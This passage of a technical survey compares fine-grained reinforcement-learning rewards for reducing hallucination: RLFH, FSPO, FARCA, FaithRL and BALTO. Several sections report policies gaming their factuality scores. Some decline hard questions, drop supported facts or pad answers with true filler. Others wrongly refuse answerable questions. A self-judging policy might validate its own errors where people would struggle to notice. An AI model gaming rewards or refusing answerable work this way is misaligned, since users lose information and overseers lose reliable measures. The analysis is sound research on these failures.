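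In this comparison, the fine-grained policy received both denser rewards and a different kind of human feedback. Another experiment in the same work comes closer to isolating the effect of density. It trained GPT-2 to continue texts without toxic language, using the automatic toxicity scorer Perspective for two versions of the reward. One version scored the finished text, and the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single score, apart from a constant, so the rewards differ only in where they arrive. Toxicity, measured on the most toxic of four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Density may not explain the whole difference, because the sentence version also used a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, which the researchers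 had tuned separately to keep fluency similar.

### What the weights did to length and completeness

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight while keeping the other two weights fixed. In separate runs, they removed one reward at a time.

| Rewards in training | Units without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
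| *Test questions* | | | | |
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |
| *Development questions* | | | | |
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
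| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, with the factuality weight unchanged, raised the share of sentences without factual errors by ten percentage points. The standard policy's improvement over the starting model was smaller, at 6.7 points. The answers became almost 50% longer and used more material from the passages. Copied background is nearly always faithful, so adding it raises the share of error-free sentences without correcting errors elsewhere in the answer. This matters because more than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked were in direct answers rather than background.

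The standard weights largely avoided this. On the development questions, the share of sentences without factual errors rose by nine points, while length grew only from 97 to 102, relevance stayed level and completeness improved. Neither omission nor obvious padding explains that pattern. Without the completeness reward, answers became only slightly shorter, which fits a scheme that gives some reward for every true sentence.

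In one published example, the trained policy corrected the starting model's claim that Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926, giving his two separate terms, in 1920–1921 and in 1926. In another, it gave an answer that some readers would call padded. Asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis, it began with the team's founding in Cleveland in 1936 and its move to Los Angeles in 1946, while ChatGPT answered in one sentence. Wu and colleagues consider such background necessary for ambiguous questions, and they asked for it in their annotation guide.

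### Claim-level checks in FoRAG

*FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) automated the checking and varied how finely both the verdicts and the reward model divided the answer. The system answers questions from retrieved web pages, so it also trains faithfulness. A language model splits each sentence into single claims and checks them against the pages. These claims can't be matched to specific words in the answer, so the system combines their verdicts into one score per sentence. A reward model learns to predict that score, either directly or by combining scores for individual tokens. In tests with Llama 2 7B on 272 English questions, GPT-4 judged 79.8% of answers consistent with their sources before reinforcement learning, 84.9% after training with one verdict per answer, 87.9% with sentence verdicts and 89.0% with claim verdicts. Average length rose from 424 to 447 tokens, so shortening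 does not explain the gain. The reward model that scored individual tokens reached only 87.1%, compared with 89.0% for the one that scored sentences, possibly because it overfitted.

### One answer through RLFH

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) introduced RLFH, which uses no annotators or separate reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues released the paper in June 2024 and published it at a conference in July 2025. The results below are from the later versions, which use Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models from the second half of 2024.

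The policy first answers a question from memory. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The policy answers that *Arthur's Magazine* was probably first, that Arthur K. Watson may have founded it in 1923, and that *First for Women* followed in 1989. It then splits its answer into sentences and each sentence into atomic facts, dropping sentences that contain none.

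The same policy then checks each claim against reference documents that software retrieves from a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. In the example, the documents show that *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846, so 1923 is wrong. The policy also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 (useless) to 5 (answers the question). Wen and colleagues convert the verdicts and ratings into numbers, using different values for each model.

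| Verdict | Qwen | Llama | Informativeness rating | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.45 | 0.2 | 5, answers the question | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Correct but hedged | 0.35 | 0.1 | 4, crucial | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vague (the documents do not settle it) | −1.0 | −1.8 | 3, relevant | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Wrong but hedged | −1.5 | −2.0 | 2, supplementary | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | −1.7 | −2.2 | 1, useless | −0.2 | −0.1 |

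If $f$ is the value of the verdict and $g$ the value of the rating, each claim earns a truth reward and each sentence earns an informativeness reward:

$$r_{\text{truth}}=f\,|g|,\qquad r_{\text{info}}=1.2\,\log\!\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g\big)\Big).$$

The sum runs over the claims in the sentence. The next table applies the Qwen values to part of the magazine answer. The verdict on the first claim and the rating of the second come from the researchers' prompts, and the other entries are plausible assumptions.

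| Claim | Verdict | Rating | Truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arthur's Magazine* was probably first | Correct | 5 | +0.56 |
| It was founded in 1923 | Wrong | 4 | −1.70 |
| Arthur K. Watson founded it | Vague | 4 | −1.00 |
| Watson was a prominent publisher | Vague | 2 | −0.10 |

The last three claims come from one sentence, so their truth rewards add up to −2.80. The same sentence gets an informativeness reward of $1.2\log(3.1)=1.36$, because that reward does not depend on whether the claims are true. Its net reward is −1.44.

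Software then assigns each reward to a token. It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the claim and its sentence, though not necessarily side by side, and places the reward on the token where the match ends. The penalty for 1923 falls on the year because the sentence mentions the year right after the founding. In the Curie answer, the penalty would fall after the year, since the extracted claim ends with "in 1921" but the sentence begins with it. RLFH is token-level in that it assigns each reward to a token, but that token may not contain the error.

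PPO then updates the policy, and the updated model writes and judges the next answers. Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They sampled one answer per question.

### What the reward values encourage

With truth rewards alone, stating a crucial claim raises Qwen's expected reward only if the claim is more than 79% likely to be correct. For Llama, the threshold is 92%. The informativeness reward adds $1.2\log 2=0.83$ for a sentence with one crucial claim, whether the claim is true or false, which lowers the thresholds to 40% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. It adds less for each further claim in the same sentence, so the thresholds for a third crucial claim are 63% and 77%.

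The logarithm applies to each sentence separately. Two crucial claims receive an informativeness reward of 1.32 in one sentence but a total of 1.66 when split across two, which encourages short sentences. Under both sets of values, a true but useless claim in its own sentence lowers the reward, which discourages filler. A true supplementary fact adds only 0.16 for Qwen but 0.68 for Llama, so Llama's reward encourages side details far more.

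The scheme also creates a sensible incentive for hedging. At a rating of 4, hedging a claim lowers the reward by 0.1 if the claim is true and raises it by 0.2 if it is false, so hedging increases the expected reward when the policy assigns the claim less than a two-thirds probability of being true. However, the published judging prompt offers only the labels "correct", "vague" and "wrong", and its example labels the hedged claim about *Arthur's Magazine* "correct". If training used that prompt, hedging a true claim did not lower the reward.

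### Results on HotpotQA, SQuADv2 and Biography

Wen and colleagues evaluated the trained models on another 256 HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension set, and FActScore's biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the claims instead of the training judge. On earlier models' biographies, its scores differed from human scores by about 4 points for two models and about 10 for a third.

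Each cell below gives the values before and after RLFH. The supported claims exclude irrelevant ones, and the score is average precision without a penalty for short answers.

| Model and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Questions declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 9.13 → 7.30 | 4.80 → 3.66 | 7% → 10% | 63.4 → 65.1 |
| Qwen, SQuADv2 | 21.09 → 17.29 | 4.82 → 3.55 | 3% → 4% | 81.3 → 83.0 |
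| Qwen, Biography | 20.91 → 17.54 | 23.13 → 15.52 | 27% → 41% | 46.7 → 52.3 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 4.57 → 6.23 | 2.44 → 2.10 | 1% → 0% | 65.2 → 71.4 |
| Llama, SQuADv2 | 22.75 → 21.23 | 6.02 → 5.32 | 2% → 1% | 77.7 → 78.6 |
| Llama, Biography | 17.65 → 17.30 | 12.54 → 10.98 | 16% → 21% | 48.7 → 55.8 |

The score rises in every row, but only Llama on HotpotQA made both more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. Qwen made fewer supported claims on all three tests. If supported claims count as much for an answer as unsupported claims count against it, Qwen's answers got worse on HotpotQA (from 4.33 to 3.64) and SQuADv2 (from 16.27 to 13.74), and improved only on biographies. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models are more conservative and present this as an expected tradeoff for greater truthfulness.

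FActScore leaves declined questions out of its average, so a model can raise its score on the biographies by declining the hardest ones. Qwen declined an additional 14% of the biographies. If its precision on those had been about 23%, dropping them would explain the whole rise in its score. Declining cannot fully explain Llama's rise. Even if every answer it newly withheld had been entirely false, its score would have reached only 51.8, and it reached 55.8.

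Some of Qwen's abstentions may be justified, since its biographies originally contained more unsupported claims than supported ones. Wen and colleagues do not report whether it could have answered the newly declined questions correctly, so it is unclear how many of these abstentions prevented errors.

To test how much the position of the reward mattered, the researchers also compared rewards for single claims with rewards summed over each sentence or the whole answer. Both models had their highest average scores over the three tests with claim-level rewards. Qwen scored 66.8 and Llama 68.6, compared with 65.1 and 64.7 with one reward per answer.

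However, claim-level rewards had opposite effects on the two models' content. On HotpotQA, Llama's supported claims fell to 3.61 with one reward per answer but rose to 6.23 with claim-level rewards. Qwen's fell to 8.09 with one reward per answer and further, to 7.30, with claim-level rewards. Llama's training also used different reward values and a stronger penalty for drift, so the experiment does not identify why the models differed.

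### When the policy is its own judge

Using the policy as the judge reduces the compute needed for training, because no second model has to be trained or loaded. A run took less than an hour and a half on 16 GPUs. The judge can also read the documents, which the policy could not do when it wrote the answer, so the same model can detect a wrong date it generated if a page gives a different one.

But the policy now performs every step of the check itself. If it fails to extract a false claim, it receives no penalty for that claim. Each update also changes how the policy judges claims, and no reward keeps those judgments accurate. Wen and colleagues warn that a model could validate its own errors, which would make the problem hard for people to notice.

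They tested the choice by training Llama with other judges. The fixed judges kept their original weights throughout.

| Judge for Llama | HotpotQA, supported / unsupported | Biography, supported / unsupported | Average score over three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RLFH | 4.57 / 2.44 | 17.65 / 12.54 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeekV2-Lite, fixed | 2.50 / 1.05 | 5.70 / 2.59 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 2.88 / 1.13 | 6.78 / 2.81 | 67.9 |
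| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | 3.35 / 2.09 | 15.06 / 8.94 | 67.5 |
| The policy itself | 6.23 / 2.10 | 17.30 / 11.00 | 68.6 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, since the judge starts from the same weights in both and either stays fixed or changes with the policy. On HotpotQA, the changing judge led to almost three more supported claims per answer and no meaningful increase in unsupported ones, which is evidence against the judge having simply become lenient. On biographies, it led to 2.2 more supported claims but also 2.1 more unsupported ones, as a more lenient judge might. For Qwen, the fixed and changing judges led to the same average score, 66.8, and the fixed judge led to more supported claims on all three tests. Updating the judge therefore had no consistent benefit, and the researchers report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is chance.

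### Whether the informativeness reward prevents avoidance

Wen and colleagues added the informativeness reward to stop the policy from refusing most questions or answering very briefly. They report no run without it, so its effect is unknown, but the judge comparison shows that it is not a reliable safeguard. With DeepSeekV2-Lite or Qwen as the judge, Llama's biographies lost more than 60% of their supported claims even though the reward still favored informative ones. Llama declined fewer biographies in these runs than before training, so it avoided errors by leaving out facts rather than by refusing.

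In a separate analysis of 5,000 HotpotQA questions, the average informativeness of Qwen's claims rose after training. This suggests that Qwen did not simply replace important claims with trivial ones. But the average does not measure how much information was lost, because an answer that drops its side details can be more informative per claim while giving the reader less information overall.

The score barely reflects such losses, as results from an earlier response-level method show. Wen and colleagues compared RLFH on Llama with supervised factuality fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own more factual answers. Supervised fine-tuning scored 54.1 on biographies, close to RLFH's 55.8, but produced only 5.7 supported claims per answer, compared with RLFH's 17.3.

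Later work ran into the same problem with other rewards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies that avoided hallucinations by including less information in their answers, and proposes countermeasures. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), rewarding only well-supported sentences made one reasoning model's answers much shorter within a few training steps. The paper concludes that training must also reward the content an answer should include. However, Li and colleagues argue that giving a fixed credit for every true token encourages padding.

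## Local fact checks that correct a whole-response signal in FSPO and FARCA

Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH build the reward from local scores and rely on PPO to assign credit to individual tokens. Two later methods start from GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer and change it only where a fact check contradicts it. Li and Ng (2025) introduced the first, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, first released as *The Hallucination Dilemma*. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) matches claims to tokens more finely and weights each verdict by how much to trust it.

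FSPO and FARCA both train reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before a final answer. Software can compare the final answer with an answer key, but this doesn't check whether the steps are true. A response that reaches the right answer through a false statement still earns the full reward, so GRPO makes the false statement more likely.

### Why rewarding final answers might increase hallucination

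Li and Ng compared six pairs of models with and without reasoning training. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of them truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and Ng also read 200 of R1's wrong answers on another test, all to questions V3 got right, and traced most of the errors to false intermediate steps.

Their theoretical explanation assumes a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and $g$ is the gradient from a correct answer, the average update is $pg$ and its variance is about $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$. Relative to the squared average, the noise is

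$$\frac{p(1-p)\|g\|^2}{p^2\|g\|^2}=\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 1 when the policy is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. Li and Ng argue that the policy must therefore keep its outputs varied to find any rewarded answer, and that varied outputs include more fabrications. They add that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns nothing, receives no gradient and stays where it is.

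These arguments explain why learning is hard, but not why a model would hallucinate more after training than before. The evidence is also mixed. Four of the six reasoning models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own. In Li and Ng's results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning generally hallucinate less.

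### How FSPO changes the advantage

FSPO splits the reasoning into sentences and checks each one against Wikipedia passages that come with the question. The policy sees only the question. A sentence gets a verdict $v_j$ of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think". The reward for the whole answer adds the average verdict over its $N$ sentences to the reward for the final answer:

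$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j.$$

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage $A_i$ per answer. FSPO then adjusts it for every token $t$ in sentence $j$:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}|A_i| & \text{if } v_j=1\\ -|A_i| & \text{if } v_j=-1\\ A_i & \text{if } v_j=0.\end{cases}$$

The verdict alone determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of a supported or contradicted sentence, so a true sentence gains probability even in a wrong answer. The size of the change still depends on how far the answer's reward is from the group average, so a false sentence in an answer with a near-average reward gets almost no correction. Li and Ng write that the gradient is never zero when the passages support or contradict a sentence, but this is true only if the rewards in the group differ.

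The verifier is HHEM-2.1, a small model from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection. The open version returns one score between 0, for no support from the evidence, and 1, for full support. This score does not distinguish statements that the evidence contradicts from statements that it does not address. In Vectara's examples, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.01 against evidence that names Berlin as the capital. "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores 0.05 against evidence that Wahlberg was a fan of Manny, which leaves the question open. Li and Ng do not explain how they turned such scores into three verdicts. If they treated a low score as a sign of contradiction, FSPO also penalised true sentences that the passages did not mention.

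### FSPO's results and two reruns

Li and Ng trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require several Wikipedia articles. They applied the factual check only to the Wikipedia questions. The table gives percentages before and after training. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the true one of two answers, and HalluQA contains Chinese questions.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
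|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Guessing on HaluEval-QA would score about 50%, so ignorance alone cannot explain why the two Instruct models started below that. Either they systematically preferred the false answer or they often failed to use the required answer format. Any reinforcement learning with this format would teach models to use it.

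The table also does not show how much ordinary GRPO would have achieved. In a separate comparison on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, FSPO outperformed both GRPO with the answer reward alone and GRPO with the average verdict added but no sentence-level correction. FSPO's answers had a higher factuality score than GRPO's and were about as long, so shorter answers do not explain that gain, though easier or vaguer statements could.

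In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) did not find the same advantage when they reran FSPO on multi-article questions, some of which lacked the evidence for an answer. They counted a response as correct if it gave the right answer or declined an unanswerable question. The third column gives the remainder, in which the model said "I don't know" to an answerable question.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Wrongly declined |
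|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FSPO | 73.0% | 11.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO | 66.0% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

On Llama, FSPO exchanged both correct and wrong answers for refusals. On Qwen, it declined more often and still made more errors.

Gui and colleagues' method, FaithRL, withholds credit from unsupported steps in a good answer and withholds the penalty from supported steps in a bad one, but it never reverses an advantage. Adding only this correction to GRPO on Qwen also encouraged refusal. Wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 12.0%, but correct answers fell from 82.8% to 77.8% and wrongful refusals rose to 10.2%.

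The combination that worked better also changed the response-level reward. The reward for a correct answer equals the starting model's error rate, the penalty for a wrong answer equals its rate of correct answers, and a refusal gets 0. Qwen started at 16.3% wrong and 59.2% correct on the training benchmark, so answering has a positive expected reward only when its confidence is above about 78%. Together, the two changes left correct answers at 82.4% and halved wrong ones to 7.3%. The local check seems to need a response-level reward that sensibly weighs refusals against correct and wrong answers.

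### How FARCA traces claims to tokens

A single verdict per sentence assigns credit wrongly when the sentence mixes true and false claims. Xie and colleagues found such mixtures common in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions. FARCA therefore uses GPT-4o to split each sentence into claims and quote the shortest distinctive piece of text for each. It then applies rules to handle repeated names and pronouns and to drop any claim without matching text. About 98.3% of claims had matching text.

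One example in the prompt splits "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer" into the quoted pieces "Marie Curie was a famous chemist", "physicist" and "writer", so a verdict against the last claim changes the credit for a single word. Other examples quote a whole clause for one claim, such as "its landmark building is Tiananmen". If GPT-4o did the same with "In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", FARCA would treat every word of it alike, much as FSPO does.

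### How reliability sets the mix

FARCA uses the open version of HHEM-2.1 and converts its score $h$ into a signed score $r=2h-1$. To judge how reliable the verdict is, it removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the new signed score is $\tilde r$, the weight of the verdict is

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-0.16}{0.2}\right),\qquad \Delta=|r-\tilde r|.$$

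The idea is that a verdict that rests on evidence should change when the evidence disappears. The value 0.16 is the median change on a sample of training data. FARCA then mixes the answer's advantage with a local one:

$$\bar A=(1-w)A+w\,r\,|A|.$$

A token in several claims receives the average of those claims' results, and a token in no claim keeps $A$. The weights are also used in the response-level reward, which adds the average of $w\,r$ over all claims to the rewards for the format and the final answer.

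Suppose a model is asked, "In which country did the first person to win two Nobel Prizes die?" Four of eight sampled responses correctly answer France, although their reasoning misdates Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1921. The other four answer Poland but give the right date, 1911. If the four responses with the correct answer all get the same reward, and the other four all get the same lower reward, the advantages are +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The verifier scores in the table are invented.

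| | False claim in a good answer | True claim in a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921 | Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 |
| Advantage of the whole answer | +1 | −1 |
| Verifier score with all the evidence | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Verifier score without the closest sentence | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Signed score $r$ | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Change $\Delta$ | 0.30 | 1.70 |
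| Weight $w$ | 0.67 | above 0.99 |
| Advantage under FARCA | −0.27 | +0.90 |
| Advantage under FSPO | −1 | +1 |

Both signs change, but the false date gets a much weaker correction. If removing the sentence had left its score at 0.05, $w$ would have been 0.31 and the advantage +0.41, so training would still have made "1921" more likely.

When the verdict and the answer's advantage point in opposite directions, the sign changes only if

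$$w>\frac{1}{1+|r|}.$$

The right-hand side is always at least one half, so a verdict whose score moves by 0.16 or less cannot reverse the whole-response signal. During training, only 36.3% of claims exceeded 0.16.

HHEM's scale probably makes it easier to protect true claims than to penalise false ones. Removing the sentence that supports a true claim can move the claim's score from near 1 to near 0, but removing the sentence that contradicts a false claim leaves the claim unsupported, so its score may stay near 0. Xie and colleagues support their reliability measure with results from three verifiers, in which verdicts that changed more when the key evidence was removed agreed more often with human labels. But that pattern could arise partly because verifiers recognise support better than contradiction.

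### What FARCA gained over ordinary GRPO

Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same kinds of questions that Li and Ng used. The hallucination score below is the average over TruthfulQA, HalluQA, HaluEval-QA and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). KnowRL gives one factual score to all of the reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, hallucination tests | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B, hallucination tests | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 |
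|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 32.2 | 13.5 | 27.2 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 9.7 | 54.8 | 7.4 | 42.6 |
| GRPO, all questions | 23.2 | 53.2 | 18.0 | 41.2 |
| KnowRL | 22.7 | 51.8 | 18.0 | 41.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 36.2 | 16.2 | 40.4 |
| FaithRL | 23.6 | 53.8 | 18.4 | 41.8 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 47.8 |

Training on mathematics alone nearly halved the hallucination scores, which supports Li and Ng's warning. But adding 2,000 factual questions more than reversed the drop, even though GRPO still rewarded only the format and the final answer. The choice of questions therefore mattered more than the local checks. Ordinary GRPO achieves about 70% of FARCA's total gain on Qwen and 64% on Llama.

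The mathematics results make it hard to tell what caused the remaining gain. FARCA applies plain GRPO to the mathematics problems, yet it beat the GRPO runs by 8 to 10 points on MATH-500 with Qwen. Removing any one of its components left that score between 61.0 and 62.8. Some other difference between the runs may explain the gap, and it could have raised the hallucination scores too. The FSPO rerun scored 36.2, which is 17 points below GRPO on problems where the two methods should train alike, so it may not be a fair baseline.

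The ablations on Qwen had small effects. Averaging the verdicts over each sentence instead of tracing them to tokens lowered the hallucination score from 25.4 to 24.4. Trusting every verdict fully had the same effect, and replacing the continuous scores with −1, 0 and +1 lowered it to 24.9. Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

They also measured how much the corrections changed training. The training signal kept its original direction for about half of the claims' text spans, kept its direction but changed in size for another 39.5%, and reversed for 10.7%. The average shift was 48.8% on a normalised scale. The average correction "strength" was 77.1% for contradicted claims in good answers and 75.6% for supported claims in bad ones. These similar figures give no sign that false claims are corrected less than true ones, but they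 can't settle the question because Xie and colleagues do not define strength.

### More information or text that is easier to check

The share of reasoning tokens that belong to a matched claim rose steadily early in FARCA's training and then fluctuated at a higher level. Xie and colleagues interpret this as factual supervision reaching more of the text. But a larger share does not necessarily mean more information. If 60 of 100 tokens belong to claims and the policy deletes 20 tokens of connecting words, the share rises to 75% without adding any facts. The share also rises if the policy replaces tentative reasoning with short encyclopedic sentences, or adds true statements that do not help answer the question.

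The update rule favours such changes. In the group of eight answers about Curie, the credits and penalties for a connecting phrase that occurs in all of them cancel out, while a well-supported claim that occurs in all of them gets about +0.9 each time, whether or not it is relevant. Gui and colleagues likewise criticise factual rewards because such rewards can produce reasoning made of true but irrelevant statements.

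FARCA's response-level reward does not prevent padding either, because it is a plain average over claims, much like factual precision. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, weights claims by importance to stop extra claims from diluting the penalty.

Claim counts and relevance checks from before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. The same curve for ordinary GRPO would show whether the factual corrections caused the rise. Xie and colleagues publish none of these. Their benchmarks also grade final answers, not the reasoning that FARCA checks.

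SimpleQA does give some evidence of better answers. Its F1 score combines the share of all questions answered correctly, $c$, with the share correct among attempted questions. The second share is at least $c$ and at most 1, so

$$\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}\le c\le F_1.$$

Untrained Qwen scored 1.33%, so it answered at most 1.33% of the questions correctly. FARCA scored 3.56%, so it must have answered at least 1.81% correctly. This gain is tiny, but more abstention alone could not have produced it. GRPO scored 2.52%, which means it answered between 1.28% and 2.52% correctly, so we can't tell whether FARCA answered more questions correctly than GRPO.

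Reliability weighting could also remove the errors that are easy to check and leave the rest, because a false claim keeps most of the credit of a good answer when the verifier cannot tie it to a particular piece of evidence. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in a model that describes images. Ten people judged 100 false descriptions from each version of the model. They caught 70% of the errors before reinforcement learning, 60% after training for accuracy alone, and 77.2% after training with larger penalties for errors on questions that people find hard to check. The researchers could apply these penalties because each training question had a reference answer, which FARCA lacks for the claims in its reasoning.

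## Balanced penalties and credits in BALTO

FSPO and FARCA keep GRPO's answer-level advantage and correct it where it conflicts with a fact check. BALTO (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization), which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, drops that advantage and computes one for each token from the fact-check verdicts alone.

A pilot study of Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with reference documents, motivated BALTO. Errors made up 2.77% of an answer's tokens on average, with a median of 1.87%, but appeared in nearly every group of eight answers. Groups with five or more flawed answers accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations. If all eight answers are flawed, a reward given only to clean answers gives GRPO no training signal. BALTO can still learn from such a group because it doesn't compare answers with each other.

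### From verdicts to balanced advantages

The verifier is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is larger than the models being trained. It receives the question, the documents and the answer, and lists the answer's factual claims with a verdict on each. For every wrong claim, it also quotes the shortest fragment that makes the claim wrong. A claim counts as wrong if the documents contradict it or do not contain it, so a true statement that the trained model adds from memory is also marked wrong.

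Software then assigns −1 to tokens in a wrong fragment, +1 to tokens in a supported claim, and 0 to all others. In the paper's example, "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" gets −1. The claim's other tokens get 0 because they are not wrong themselves but belong to an unsupported claim.

If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ right ones, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if its label is } -1\\[2pt] N^-/N^+ & \text{if its label is } +1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if its label is } 0.\end{cases}$$

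Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has 4 wrong tokens, 40 right ones and 56 neutral ones. Each wrong token gets −1 and each right token gets 4/40 = +0.1. The penalties add up to −4 and the credits to +4, so the total is zero. Li and colleagues designed this balance to move probability from unsupported to supported text without making the answer as a whole less likely.

The balance also limits the reward for padding. With 80 right tokens instead of 40, each would get only 0.05, and the total credit would still be 4. But BALTO divides each answer's update by its number of labelled tokens, so adding 40 tokens of true filler would raise the divisor from 44 to 84 and nearly halve the correction for each wrong token.

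An answer without errors has $N^-=0$, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. This is deliberate, because always rewarding correct text would encourage the policy to add redundant safe claims. The drawback is that training never directly reinforces error-free answers. If four of eight biographies of Curie give 1911 and contain no errors, and the other four give 1921, training makes "1921" less likely without directly reinforcing "1911". The correct year gets credit only in answers that contain an error elsewhere.

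### Correction or omission

BALTO uses its penalties as advantages, not as rewards that a value function passes back to earlier tokens. When the policy writes "In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the penalty lowers the probability of "1921" after "In" but leaves the probability of "In" unchanged. This directly trains the policy to write something else after "In", not to avoid mentioning a date.

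The replacement for the penalized year depends on which tokens the policy already assigns high probability. In a simplified policy with a separate score for every possible next token, a penalty on one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities. If a supplied document gives the correct year, 1911, that year will probably be among the most likely alternatives. A model that answers from memory has no document to make the correct year more likely. Li and colleagues suggest retrieving evidence to extend BALTO to questions without documents, but they have not tested this.

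Two features of the rule still favour avoidance. First, when the policy invents a whole sentence, the shortest wrong fragment may be the entire claim. The penalty then reaches the sentence's first word, and the policy learns not to start the sentence. Penalising the whole of every false claim would have this effect for wrong dates and figures too. Dropping an invented claim is often right, but dropping a true claim because the verifier failed to confirm it loses correct information. Second, vague phrases get as much credit as precise ones. If the verifier accepts "early in the twentieth century", each token in the phrase gets the same credit as the digits of "1911", with less risk of a penalty.

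### What the two theorems prove

Li and colleagues argue that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's because most tokens have little or no weight. Under GRPO, the squared advantage averages 1, so if the gradients of different tokens are unrelated, the variance of the update grows with the length of the answer, $T$. BALTO's penalties and credits have a combined absolute weight of $2N^-$. In the worst case, all the gradients point the same way and the weights add up before squaring, which gives a sufficient condition for BALTO to have the lower variance:

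$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]<T.$$

The researchers concede that a small share of wrong tokens does not guarantee this, because the left side grows with the square of the answer's length. The table uses the average from the pilot study for answers of several lengths.

| Length $T$ | Wrong tokens at 2.77% | $4(N^-)^2$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 31 | Met |
| 300 | 8.3 | 276 | Met |
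| 500 | 13.9 | 767 | Not met |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 3,069 | Not met |

The limit is about 326 tokens if every answer has the average share of errors. Real answers vary, which raises the average of $(N^-)^2$ and lowers the limit. If the standard deviation of $N^-$ equals its mean, the limit falls to 163 tokens, or roughly 120 words.

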